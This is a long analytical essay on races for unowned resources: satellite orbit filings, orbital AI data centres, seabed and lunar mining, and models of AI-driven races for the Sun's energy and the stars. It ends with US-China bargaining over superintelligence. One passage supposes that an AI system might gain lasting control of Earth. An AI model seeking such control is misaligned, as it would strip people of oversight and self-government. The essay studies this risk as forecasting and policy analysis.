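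The second column gives less reason for pessimism than the theory did. Ten or twelve countries agreed, and the Antarctic Treaty has since grown to 56 members. Checking compliance was easy in all four cases, partly because a government has to announce a territorial claim if it wants others to respect it. This makes a freeze on claims easier to police than a freeze on research or weapons.

The last column may matter most. No existing claimant had to surrender anything, and claimants with incompatible claims could each say at home that theirs was intact. A freeze becomes harder with every claim it has to preserve or cancel, so the number of claims people make now affects whether a later pause is possible.

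### Reserving orbits

Article II prevents anyone from owning an orbit. But satellites also need radio frequencies, and two satellites using the same frequency in the same part of the sky interfere with each other. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, keeps a register of who plans to use which frequencies and where. National governments file on behalf of their companies. In some frequency bands, whoever files first has priority.

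Tonga had no satellites, but in 1988 it set up a company, Tongasat, to file for orbital positions, according to a presentation published by the ITU. By March 1990 it had registered sixteen positions in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, where a satellite stays over the same point on the ground. These were among the best unoccupied positions for linking Asia with the Pacific. Intelsat, which then ran most international satellite links, objected. Tonga settled for six and leased positions to foreign companies.

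A filing for such a position lapses unless a satellite uses it within a set time. Satellite Today's *Tonga Maneuvers To Save Slot* (2003) gives the limit then as six years plus an extension, and describes Tonga's efforts to use one of its positions before the filing ran out. Other operators have kept their claims to positions by parking an ageing satellite in one for a few months and then moving it to the next. This is the kind of waste one would expect from a rule that rewards occupying a position, though moving an old satellite is much cheaper than building a new one.

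In lower orbits, companies can file for thousands of satellites at once. Until 2019, a single satellite was enough to secure the frequencies for a whole constellation (Zhang, *A Milestone Approach for NGSO Systems*, 2022). Governments then agreed on a stricter rule for certain frequency bands. A company has seven years from its filing to start, and must then have 10% of its satellites in orbit within two more years, 50% within five and all of them within seven (Main Engine Cut Off, *ITU Updates Megaconstellations Milestones*, 2019). If it falls short, it loses rights in proportion.

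In *One million (paper) satellites*, Falle, Wright and colleagues counted the constellations of ten or more satellites filed in the ITU's database from 2017 to 2022, after trying to remove repeated filings for the same satellites. They found more than 300 constellations with over a million satellites in total, 115 times the number then operating. Filings for more than 900,000 of these satellites came after governments adopted the milestones.

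The weak penalty probably explains this. Suppose a company files for 100,000 satellites and launches 5,000 in fourteen years. It keeps rights for 5,000, the same number it would have if it had filed for only 5,000. The milestones take away only the unused part of a claim, so a company loses almost nothing by claiming too much. Falle and colleagues mention deposits and higher fees for large filings as possible remedies, and note that governments had earlier rejected fees meant to discourage over-filing.

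The largest filing in their data, for 337,320 satellites, came from Rwanda in 2021, apparently on behalf of a French company. According to *Shock plan for 327,000 satellite constellation*, Rwanda asked the ITU not to publish it yet, because competitors might copy the idea and "submit filings before us". This is unusually direct evidence of preemption, although the account is second-hand. The company later moved to a smaller plan, filed through France. Tonga also still files for foreign companies. In 2023 SpaceX, the American rocket company that runs the Starlink internet satellites, filed for 29,988 satellites through Tonga, according to de Selding (2023) in *SpaceX files 29,988-satellite W-band network*.

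In the last week of December 2025, China filed for more than 200,000 satellites. Two constellations of 96,714 each make up most of the total, and the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reports that the same newly registered research institute filed for both. *The 200,000-Satellite Filing* (Grey, 2026) argues that the scale alone rules out a plan for early deployment. *Satellite industry set for rapid expansion* (Cheng and Ma, 2026), an article in another state outlet, stresses that China must still pass a technical review and launch on schedule. If the deployment milestones apply to both constellations, China needs about 19,300 of these satellites in orbit by the end of 2034, more than the number of active satellites worldwide in May 2026.

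### Satellites for AI computing

A month later, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, for permission to launch one million satellites to serve as AI data centres. In orbits that follow the line between day and night, solar panels get almost constant sunlight. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the company's description of the project as a first step towards a civilisation "that can harness the Sun’s full power".

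Other American companies applied over the following months. The planned numbers below come from Shi and Christensen (2026), in *To ODC or not to ODC*, and the numbers in orbit from newspace.im's *Space Data Center Constellations* (2026):

| Company | Country | Planned satellites | Launched by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | United States | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Starcloud | United States | 88,000 | 1 |
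| Blue Origin | United States | 51,600 | 0 |
| Cowboy Space | United States | 20,000 | 0 |
| ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab | China | 2,800 | 12 |

These five had therefore launched 13 of the more than 1.16 million satellites planned. The plans also come before the satellites are profitable. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* estimates that such satellites are unlikely to provide a meaningful share of computing before 2030.

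SpaceX had asked the FCC for permission to launch a million satellites without launch deadlines or a bond, the usual conditions for keeping such permission. The FCC approved the million satellites on 25 November 2026 but set deadlines. *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) reports that SpaceX must launch one satellite by November 2033, 10% of the total by 2035, 50% by 2038 and the rest by 2040. If it only just met the 2035 deadline, it would have to launch 400,000 satellites in the next three years, or about 365 a day, to meet the 2038 one.

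The approval doesn't give SpaceX any exclusive rights. The satellites will communicate mainly by laser, and CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* explains that they may use radio only as a backup, with no protection from interference by others. The ITU and the FCC mainly allocate radio frequencies, and Shi and Christensen warn that the agencies' procedures may not deal adequately with physical crowding, especially by satellites that hardly use radio. Several of the planned constellations would share the same sunlit orbits at 600 to 1,000 kilometres. If no agency divides up that space, the companies that launch first will fill it, and later ones will have to avoid their satellites.

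This would be first possession in practice, if not in law, though less permanent than a land claim. Satellites in low orbits commonly last five to ten years, so a company that stops launching replacements gradually loses its place, unless its dead satellites stay up and make the orbit dangerous for everyone.

It is hard to tell how much of this comes from fear of rivals. Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, presented the approval as a way to extend America's lead in "Super Intelligence", and the companies argue that delay would hurt American competitiveness. But the companies all face the same demand for AI computing and hope for the same fall in launch costs, so they might have applied within months of each other anyway. Some of the applications may also be intended to attract capital more than to hold a place in orbit. The satellites were a key part of SpaceX's plan to sell shares to the public,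 and the company's filing to investors called the technology unproven and its commercial future uncertain.

### Mining the deep seabed

The Law of the Sea Convention created the International Seabed Authority, which controls mining on the seabed beyond national limits. The Authority has issued about 30 contracts for exploration but none for commercial mining, because its members have never agreed on the rules. More than 35 countries want a moratorium or a pause.

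The Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, an American law of 1980, lets the government license its own companies to mine the deep seabed. It disclaims American sovereignty over the seabed, much as later laws do for the Moon. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) issued four exploration licences in 1984. The defence company Lockheed Martin still held two of them in 2025 but had not mined anything, so the gap between claim and use has lasted forty years, longer than any in the Scramble for Africa.

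In April 2025 President Trump ordered NOAA to speed up licensing under this law. Within days an American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to mine in the Pacific. The application included an area that another of the company's subsidiaries already held under a contract with the Seabed Authority. The authority's secretary-general objected that no country may license mining there on its own, and in July its council ordered an inquiry into whether contractors were keeping to their contracts.

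Other companies have followed. Schuler's *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (2026) reported in June that Deep Sea Minerals Corp. had passed an early stage of the process. On 30 September, conservation groups sued over NOAA's certification of The Metals Company's exploration application. It was the first certification since Trump took office, and several more applications were pending, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that the company expects NOAA to decide by mid-December. The company's shares rose 13% that morning.

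The government has also leased seabed in its own waters, where its title is not in doubt. *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) reports that in November 2026 one company bid $6 million for 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre for an area nearly the size of Greece. A company that expected to mine soon and faced strong competition would have bid more. The price looks more like that of an option to mine if metal prices rise or mining machines improve.

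The American licences test whether refusing to recognise claims discourages people from making them. Most governments consider the Seabed Authority the only body that can grant rights in international waters, so title under an American licence is doubtful, and in theory that doubt should make claimants wait. It doesn't seem to have put off the applicants. They may expect the American market to be large enough to absorb the metal, or expect other governments to give in once mining has started.

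The seabed also shows how a pause can fail when a capable country stays outside it. The members of the Seabed Authority have in practice held off mining for thirty years, but the United States never agreed to wait. Its attitude changed as the minerals became more valuable to it, mainly because China dominates the processing of several metals used in batteries and weapons. This fits the suspicion about freezes better than anything in Antarctica does.

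### Resources and safety zones on the Moon

Governments have treated mining on the Moon like fishing on the high seas. They claim no ownership of the ground but let people own what they take from it. The United States passed such a law in 2015, and Luxembourg (2017), the United Arab Emirates (2019) and Japan (2021) followed. Common Wealth argues that until recently people read Article II as barring private ownership of space resources too. Martinez and Johnson find nothing in the treaty that gives humanity as a whole a property right in space. The text is vague enough for both readings, so what governments do next will probably decide which prevails.

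In 2020 NASA, the American space agency, tried to shape that practice by signing four contracts to buy lunar soil from private companies. The contracts were worth $25,001 in total, and one was for a single dollar. NASA hardly needed the soil, but its administrator openly wanted to set a precedent for buying and selling it.

In October 2020, the United States and seven other countries signed the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles for exploring the Moon and beyond. About 60 countries had signed by early 2026, but China and Russia, which plan a lunar base together, had not. Under the accords, extracting a resource does not "inherently constitute national appropriation". Signatories agree to announce "safety zones" around their operations, where other activity might cause harmful interference, and to consult each other before entering.

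Safety zones are sensible because a lander's engines can throw dust at high speed for long distances, and crews digging near each other need to coordinate. On paper, a zone is a warning and gives no title. The accords require it to be reasonable in size and to end when the operation does, and they preserve the right of free access to every part of the Moon.

But the most useful places on the Moon are small. Near the south pole, a few ridges get sunlight for most of the year, and nearby craters probably contain ice. A zone only a kilometre or two across could cover the best part of a ridge, and an operator could hold it for decades by keeping a machine running there. That would give operators a reason to send a machine early, even if it did little. Sponsors of a later mission might land elsewhere rather than find out how much consultation the first operator expects. The accords do not oblige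 China and Russia to respect such a zone, but the two countries could announce zones of their own and ask for the same treatment.

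## Models and forecasts: a race for resources beyond Earth

Companies and governments are now claiming a thin shell around Earth, a few ridges on the Moon and some of the seabed. Even a million satellites would collect less than a trillionth of the Sun's output. Some researchers expect a far larger race if advanced AI makes it possible to build industry in space quickly.

Nobody has observed a race for resources beyond Earth. No factory has built a copy of itself without human labour, and no machine has settled another star system. The forecasts therefore rest on models and personal judgment, and some are little more than informed guesses.

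### How AI could bring distant resources within reach

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe two steps, the first of which is automated research. The world's human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. In early 2025 they estimated that AI research capacity, measured in equivalent human researchers, was growing about 25-fold a year. Total research effort would therefore multiply very quickly once AI matched human researchers.

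Research effort has diminishing returns, because people make the easy discoveries first and parallel teams get in each other's way. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of progress into a decade would take a 600-fold increase in effort over that decade. They raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Their cautious projection of AI growth gives a ten-million-fold increase. This leaves a wide margin for error, but the projection assumes that AI can replace human researchers in nearly everything they do.

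The second step is industry that builds more of itself. Today, a mine that buys more excavators also has to hire more drivers, so machines alone cannot multiply the economy. That limit would disappear if AI and robots could do the drivers' work and also build the excavators and the factories that make them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think industrial output might then double every few years or even every few months. Self-copying can be faster still, since living things can double in number in days or weeks.

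Growth like this would eventually reach limits on Earth. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, roughly 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the planet. Solar farms on less than 2% of the world's oceans or deserts could supply a hundred times as much, almost seven doublings from today's use. If fusion plants produced half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth, about twelve doublings from today, their waste heat would warm the planet by tens of degrees. But Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, so space could allow more than thirty further doublings.

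MacAskill and Moorhouse count a race for these resources among the main challenges of such a period. They point out that a country or company could come to dominate all the others this way without attacking anyone, or even making anyone poorer in absolute terms. That would make it hard to know when to object, because a government that has lost no territory and is only growing more slowly than its neighbour may not see an emergency until it is too late to respond.

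### Three stages of a race

One model divides the race into three stages by what the winner would control. In the first, a government, company or AI system could gain lasting control of Earth, either through the most capable AI or through machines that copy themselves. If nobody does, the contest moves on to the Sun's energy, and if nobody wins that, to the rest of the galaxy. The model puts rough odds of about 70% on the first stage deciding humanity's long-term course, 30% on the second, and almost nothing on the third. These odds are a subjective judgment, not the result of a calculation.

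The third stage matters so little because the Sun is the best place to start a journey to the stars. Suppose one group spends all its resources on an expedition to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, while another stays behind and builds solar collectors around the Sun. The trip would probably take around a century by rocket. A laser could push a very light craft much faster, but the group at home could block the beam. That group would also soon have far more energy to launch its own craft, which could overtake the first expedition.

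The prize in the second stage is a Dyson swarm, an enormous number of solar collectors in separate orbits around the Sun. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. If a swarm caught a thousandth of that and turned a fifth of what it caught into useful power, it would supply nearly 4 billion times as much as humanity uses today.

A company could start a swarm by landing machines on an asteroid to make collectors from its silicon and metals. The collectors would power more mining, which would provide material for more collectors. Because each round is larger than the last, nearly all the building happens at the end. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg published a plan in 2013 for building a swarm out of the planet Mercury. In their plan, mining takes 31 years and produces 99% of the material in the last four.

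In the three-stage model, a group that sets off this feedback has about 80 times its original collector area after four years and about 150 times after five. A rival that starts four years late would therefore have to start with about 80 times as much collector area as the first group did to match it. If the first group spent $500 million, the second would need about $40 billion, and it might not be able to build and launch that much equipment at any price.

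The first group could take over without having planned to. In one scenario, one or two companies dominate asteroid mining in the 2030s. One of them starts making solar panels in space to power its own mines, and others notice only later that it is five years ahead in a process where they cannot catch up. The company uses more and more sunlight, which current space law permits, without anyone filing a claim to the Sun.

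### What a head start is worth

The figure of 80 assumes that both groups have the same technology, reinvest everything and leave each other alone. It also depends on how quickly the collectors multiply. Suppose two groups start with equal investments, grow at the same steady rate and keep whatever sunlight they reach first. When no sunlight is left to take, the leader holds these shares:

| Head start | Doubling every 5 years | Doubling every year | Doubling every month |
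|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50.3% | 51.4% | 66.7% |
| 1 year | 53.5% | 66.7% | 99.98% |
| 4 years | 63.5% | 94.1% | over 99.99% |

Whether the first mover would win depends on how quickly industry doubles. A one-year lead would matter very little if industry doubled every five years, but would be almost decisive if it doubled every month. Estimates of the doubling time differ enormously. Armstrong and Sandberg allowed five years to build each collector, while someone who expects advanced robotics might allow days or weeks.

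The table leaves out differences in growth rate, which can matter more than a head start. Suppose the leader starts with ten million watts of collectors and doubles its industry every twelve months, while a follower starts four years later at the same size but doubles every ten months. The follower would draw level 24 years after the leader began, when each would be collecting less than a trillionth of the Sun's output, and would pull ahead after that. A latecomer could plausibly have better machines because it can study the leader's mistakes, although the leader could copy the improvements.

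It's also unclear whether two groups could share the Sun peacefully once both had large swarms of solar collectors. Either group could put collectors closer to the Sun and shade the other's. The other could then move its own closer still, until the heat stopped them from going further. The group with the better design would win that contest, even if it had started later.

A leader might be able to hide a small mining project, but probably not one large enough to be decisive. Thin collectors turned edge-on to Earth would be very hard to see from here, and so would anything on the far side of the Sun. But collectors that do useful work give off heat, and a few infrared telescopes in other parts of the solar system could look for it. Astronomers have already searched for this kind of heat around other stars. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) cites a survey of 230 Sun-like stars which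 found that nothing near them was intercepting as much as 1% of their light.

### Why the Sun might not decide it

One objection to the model is that rivals would not give anyone a four-year lead. If a one-year gap is decisive, every group that has the technology will know this and start straight away, since waiting a year would be like a modern country choosing not to grow for a century. Settlers in the land-race model claim land decades too soon for the same reason. If every group starts immediately, a lopsided result becomes less likely and a wasteful race more likely.

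A weaker power might, however, have a different strategy from everyone else. It could put a huge share of its budget into space while stronger countries were busy competing on Earth, or it could already own the mines and factories in orbit. This would work only if the others failed to notice, or noticed but thought they had better uses for the money. Britain and France both made similar misjudgments about Africa, though they usually overvalued what a rival was about to take.

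Another objection is that growth on Earth may decide the outcome before expansion into space does. The same robots that could build a swarm could also build factories in Texas or Guangdong, where there is air, water and an electricity grid. Earth has room for at least seven doublings, and leads could widen during them, especially if growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger. Suppose one bloc has 60% of world output and another has 40%, they don't trade, and each bloc's growth rate is proportional to its size. The larger bloc's share rises to 69% by the time its output has grown two and a half times, and to 86% by the time it has grown tenfold. A bloc with that much of the world economy could presumably control who goes to space. If both blocs instead grew at the same constant rate, the larger bloc's share would stay at 60%.

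The construction times are the weakest part of the model. In it, a swarm begins between 2035 and 2060 and takes 20 to 60 years to build, but this range is based on unpublished calculations, conversations with a few specialists and Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, which leaves out the cost of refining materials and building infrastructure. A starting colony of a million tonnes could grow to the mass of Mercury in about four years if it doubled every month, but would need more than 200 years if it doubled every five years. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan takes 31 years because each generation of collectors supplies enough energy to mine the material for many times as many new ones.

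It is also unknown what would limit the growth in practice. Possible limits include the difficulty of getting rid of waste heat, a shortage of a single rare element needed for computers or engines, radiation damage, and the difficulty of sending power across millions of kilometres. Asteroid-mining companies are small, and the whole field is a very long way from building a self-copying factory. Getting there quickly would probably take a programme bigger than the Apollo Moon landings, which would be difficult to keep secret.

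### A race between the United States and China

If a race to industrialise the solar system started soon, the United States would have a large lead in rockets. *A Match Made Under Heaven*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 8,163 Starlink satellites in working orbits in December 2025. China's three largest planned constellations had 246 satellites between them, out of an intended total of about 38,000.

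In *ForeWord*, a November 2026 podcast episode from Forethought, researchers Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in regular use. They consider whether the US could use this lead to lock rivals out of space, and how those rivals might fight back by jamming or hacking satellites, blinding them with lasers from the ground, or striking launch sites. They also ask whether a lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead in industry on Earth.

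Parrack and Davidson list several advantages of being first to industrialise the solar system. The first mover could fill scarce orbits and build with material it did not have to launch from Earth. It would also have more chances to learn by trying and more experience with robots in space.

This last advantage may make rockets less important. If industry in space can grow from local material, a latecomer needs to launch only enough equipment to get started, and one per cent of a very large launch capacity might be plenty for that. A lead in rockets would then last only if the leader used it to stop others from launching, which would mean a confrontation between nuclear powers. Parrack expects the United States to build the means to dominate space but not use them. Without a blockade, the American lead would last roughly until China launched its first self-sufficient factory.

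That time may be getting shorter. In mid-2026 Semafor still described China as having no reusable rocket. But that same year, on the Aspen Security Forum panel *Out of This World*, the space policy analyst Kari Bingen said that a state-owned Long March rocket had just demonstrated booster recovery for the first time. American companies have done this for years, and recovering a rocket once is much easier than flying it every few days.

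Americans who want to move faster in space often argue that otherwise China will get there first. Delian Asparouhov, who founded the space manufacturing company Varda, told Semafor that whoever gets business in low Earth orbit working "by default basically wins the rest of the solar system", and that he did not want the Chinese to work it out first. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, warned in *The Final Frontier* (2025) that if America gives up its lead, other countries could come to depend on Chinese systems and standards for a long time.

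These statements resemble Rosebery's speech about pegging out claims for the future, and they deserve the same caution. Asparouhov's company would benefit from public money for low Earth orbit, and the commission's job is to look for threats from China. The statements are good evidence that fear of a rival persuades American audiences, but they do little to show that controlling low Earth orbit leads to control of anything else.

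There may also be more than two competitors. The Belfer Center's *The New Space Race* describes a contest in which many states are pursuing their own launchers, satellites and missions, with the Moon's south pole as its most visible part. Having more competitors would make waiting harder, since each state would have to trust several others. But Parrack and Davidson think the prospect of a race could shape a "grand bargain" between the United States and China even if no race takes place. If both governments expect a lead to be decisive but don't know which of them will have it, they have a reason to agree on shares beforehand.

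### The price of reaching other galaxies

Other stars are the next resource after the Sun, and reaching them would take surprisingly little energy. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the Sun produces enough energy in less than a minute to send out 10 billion one-kilogram probes, about one for every reachable galaxy, at 99% of the speed of light. The probes' kinetic energy alone equals about 14 seconds of the Sun's output. Most of the probes would still need around 30 billion years to arrive.

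In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) summarises the plan that he and Armstrong published five years earlier. A civilisation would use a small part of its solar system to send self-copying probes to every reachable galaxy. Each probe would build an industrial base on arrival, then send copies to the surrounding stars. Sandberg and Armstrong wanted only to show that physics allows settlement on this scale, and did not look for the fastest way to do it.

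The energy needed to launch a probe depends heavily on what it has to carry. Sandberg mentions payloads ranging from 500 tonnes down to 30 grams or less. Accelerating 10 billion payloads to 99% of the speed of light would take less than half a second of the Sun's output if each weighed 30 grams, and 83 days of it if each weighed 500 tonnes. Nobody has built a self-copying factory of any size, so nobody knows which figure is more realistic.

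A probe also has to slow down, usually by carrying fuel. At half the speed of light, each kilogram delivered requires a launch mass of 1.7 kilograms with a theoretically perfect rocket, about 100 kilograms with a fusion rocket and about 920,000 kilograms with a fission rocket. The expansion of the universe slows the most distant probes without any need for fuel, but it does not help those going to nearby stars. Dust is also a hazard, because a grain that hits a probe at these speeds explodes. Even so, a civilisation with a working Dyson swarm would probably have enough energy for the launches, and building the swarm and the probes would be harder.

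### Competition that selects for speed

If reaching the stars is so cheap, a race for them might seem harmless. Hanson explains how it could nevertheless consume most of what it reaches. In his model, colonists send out "seeds", small craft that settle at an "oasis" such as a star, grow there and send out seeds of their own. The number of new colonies that each colony founds is

G = R / (C × A)

where R is the resources it has built up by the time it launches, C is the cost of a seed, and A is the number of seeds it has to launch for one to survive the trip.

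A colony that waits until it can launch 1,000 seeds, of which one in 100 survives, founds ten new colonies. If a few of its descendants leave as soon as they have 100 seeds, they found only one colony each time, but they gain distance on the others in every generation. After enough generations they are far ahead, where all the empty stars are, and the patient colonists arrive to find those stars taken. Colonists who leave with fewer than 100 seeds found less than one colony on average and die out.

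The front therefore ends up with colonists for whom G is exactly 1. They use all their growth for speed and for replacing lost seeds, so the colonies at the front never become more numerous. This is complete rent dissipation, as in Gordon's fishery. Hanson compares this to a fire that burns through the "cosmic commons" while "leaving slow-burning trunks mostly untouched". Colonists take the resources that support quick growth, ignore those that need long projects and move on.

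This outcome can arise even if nobody wants it. The first colonists may have many different aims, and most may hope to build lasting civilisations. *The Great Filter* describes how those who travel too slowly, stay too long or choose not to multiply are outnumbered by the rest. Competition therefore favours colonists who hurry, even if no one's aims change.

Even these colonists would not leave home as early as possible. Hanson finds that if the risk per light year is constant, those at the front launch only when growth at their current star begins to slow. Until then, waiting another year increases what they can launch by enough to outweigh the delay. He suggests that such colonists would stay in the solar system until its economic growth had started to slow. So colonists in this model of an extreme race also have a reason to wait, though they would spend the time building up resources rather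 than deciding how to use the stars.

The result depends on open access. Hanson assumes that nobody enforces property rights in empty star systems, because it is hard to see how anyone could enforce them against craft moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. He also needs many independent colonies with different aims, and enough generations for selection to work. If colonists could own a distant star without getting there first, they would gain much less from speed. Ten years later, Hanson (2008) made this condition more prominent in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, where he writes that the kind of colonists who prevail depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behaviour "during a crucial era".

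The computer scientist Wei Dai suggested that regions would race only at their borders and leave their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson (1998), in the email *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, doubted that the interiors would stay that way for long, but said that someone would have to work out a model to be sure. In his own model, colonists who fall behind inherit their ancestors' hurry and try to catch up. But a civilisation that cares about more than speed could behave like the fastest colonists until it had secured its stars, and only then use them for something better. It would lose little by having good aims if it could keep them intact while it hurried.

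### When the richer side wins

Sandberg reaches a milder conclusion than Hanson because he imagines longer journeys. Colonists who launch directly at distant galaxies give selection only a few generations to act on, compared with a great many if they hop from star to star. He finds that a civilisation would burn very few resources for speed compared with those it would reach, because dust and radiation limit how fast a probe can usefully go.

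He also assumes that nobody can profitably steal a settled star. A defender about to lose could destroy the star's resources, and the invader would then have spent its own resources for nothing. If that is right, the first arrival keeps the star permanently, which makes the race more important and later wars less likely.

Sandberg then considers two groups that start from the same place at the same time. If each can see what the other is doing, the one with more resources wins everything, because it can send the same probes to the same places slightly faster. The weaker group can concentrate on a few targets, but the stronger one can match it there. The weaker group's best hope is surprise, which gives it a reason to launch early and in secret.

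Launching early can also be a mistake. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources heads straight for a target 200 light years away and arrives after about 240 years. A group with the other 20% would take about 361 years to do the same. But if the poorer group first settles nearby stars and uses their resources to launch a faster probe, it arrives first, after 214 years. To beat its rival, it has to spend between seven and forty years gathering resources. The richer group could have prevented this by taking the nearby stars itself.

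Over great distances, a probe can arrive sooner by launching much later with better technology. A probe that leaves d years later but travels at speed v₂ instead of v₁ arrives first over a distance L if L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) is greater than d. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so improving a probe from 90% to 91% of the speed of light would justify a delay of about 30,000 years. For Alpha Centauri, the same improvement would justify a delay of less than three weeks. A rush to launch probes is therefore much more likely for nearby stars than for distant galaxies, and most likely for the Sun's energy, where travel takes months or years and growth begins on arrival.

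Settlement would take few resources, but Sandberg does not think this makes every form of it safe to allow. Groups that are millions of light years apart cannot enforce an agreement or even discuss one, so the only shared rules they will have are those they left with. He and two colleagues have argued elsewhere that most of the value of the universe's resources lies in using them in the very distant future, when the same energy could do up to 10³⁰ times as much. Settlers who used up their share early, in a conflict or because they expected someone else to take it, could lose nearly all of that value.

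## Where the historical comparison fits advanced AI and where it breaks

The thousands of people who raced for land in Oklahoma had no practical way to negotiate with one another first. Only a few governments and companies are likely to have the most capable AI, and they already know who their rivals are, so they could negotiate more easily. That is probably the best reason to expect a race for space to go differently from a land run.

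The scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* depends on the United States and China agreeing in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans in every way. Nobody then builds it until 2040. *AI 2040* calls this proposal "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, explains why the two governments might manage this. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, all in the United States, China or countries under their influence. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips. China might accept the agreement because it is behind, so an enforced tie would be an improvement.

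Chips offer a means of control that the Scramble lacked, because no government in 1884 could have controlled its rivals' supply of quinine or Maxim guns. But Africa's partition also involved few claimants, and small numbers make any agreement easier, including one to divide everything immediately. In Antarctica, twelve governments, seven of them with claims, agreed to a freeze. In Africa, about seven European powers negotiated constantly over who would get what and divided most of the continent.

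The number of claimants might also grow. *Introducing Plan A* warns that chips and algorithms improve every year, so an AI that takes a city-sized data centre to train today might later need only a university's computers. Inspectors could not find every computer cluster of that size. The essay concludes that the two governments have a few decades at most to get what they want from a deal.

Each claim also matters more when there are few claimants. A settler who got a second plot could not use it to dominate Oklahoma, but Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that one country or company could use unowned resources in the solar system to make a temporary technological lead last. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* goes further and treats wealth on Earth mainly as a means of winning control of the Sun's energy.

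Growth on Earth could undo an agreement even if nobody claimed anything in space. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of the American economy to China's would increase about ninefold in ten years. Plan A therefore restricts AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor. The governments that froze territorial claims in Antarctica never had to limit each other's growth at home, which is much more to ask.

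### If holding is easier than taking

Germany's enemies took its African colonies about thirty years after it claimed them. A colony around another star might be much harder to take, because attackers would have to carry everything across light years while defenders could draw on the star. If so, early claims would last, and people would have more reason to hurry. In the earlier example of a plot of land, removing a 2% yearly risk of losing the plot moves the race from year 46 to year 23.

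Strong defences would also remove one of the main reasons for claiming land early. If Britain had been sure of holding Egypt, it would have had less need for a fort on the Upper Nile. Strong defences would probably have led Salisbury to race less and Rosebery, who wanted as much of the world as possible, to race more.

Closer to Earth, attack may be easier than defence. Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) discusses the interceptors that the United States plans to put in orbit for its Golden Dome missile defence system, and whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence. A government that expected to lose its deterrent this way might act before the interceptors were in place. Fear therefore seems more likely than ambition to start a race in Earth orbit, while the reverse seems true of a race for the stars.

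### Bargaining before anyone knows who will win

Two people can insure each other's houses only before either burns down. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this idea to the United States and China. In its example, each controls 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower everyone else. The winner will control 10,000 units and the loser 1. With a deal, each gets 5,000.

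The essay assumes that each government cares about the order of magnitude of what it controls, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. On that assumption, an even chance of 10,000 or 1 is worth the same as 100 units for certain, and the deal offers fifty times that. The same arithmetic gives the smallest guaranteed amount that each side should accept at other odds:

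| Chance that the United States wins | Least the US should accept | Least China should accept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 75% | 1,000 | 10 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 |

An even split is therefore possible until one side is about 92% sure of winning. Above that, the favourite will still prefer some deal to a gamble but will want more than half. A government that is certain to win has no reason to share. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise argues that agreements to share power have to be made before superintelligence arrives.

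The result depends heavily on how much the governments want. If a government valued every unit equally, an even chance of getting 10,000 units would be worth about as much to it as 5,000 for certain, so it would gain nothing by sharing. Rosebery sounded more like he thought this way. Leaders who want to spread one way of life or one set of values across the universe might too, and a deal would most need to restrain them.

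Early bargains have held up fairly well. Britain kept to Leopold's map of the Congo even after Katanga turned out to be valuable. The Antarctic Treaty allowed for a review after thirty years, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable Antarctic resources would be. Forethought suggests this provision may have made the treaty possible.

Early bargaining conflicts with reflecting first, because people would divide up resources before they understood what they were giving away. The essay suggests limiting such deals to ownership, which would let the owners decide later how to use the resources. But people who lost out in a bad division would still have less say in that decision.

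### What would bind the winner

Britain gave up one province by respecting Leopold's map, but a government with a decisive advantage would give up half of everything by keeping its promise. No rival would be strong enough to punish it for cheating. In the closest case in this history, the United States broke or rewrote many of its treaties with the western tribes once the balance of power had shifted.

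One remedy is to prevent either side from getting that far ahead. Both would grow in step, watch each other and retaliate against small breaches. With the payoffs in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two governments that faced the choice every year could keep waiting as long as each valued next year's payoff at least a third as much as this year's. That calculation fails if a single breach can win everything, because the other side could not retaliate later. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 addressed a similar problem by limiting missile defences so that both sides stayed vulnerable. But a government might be able to build up a decisive technology in secret.

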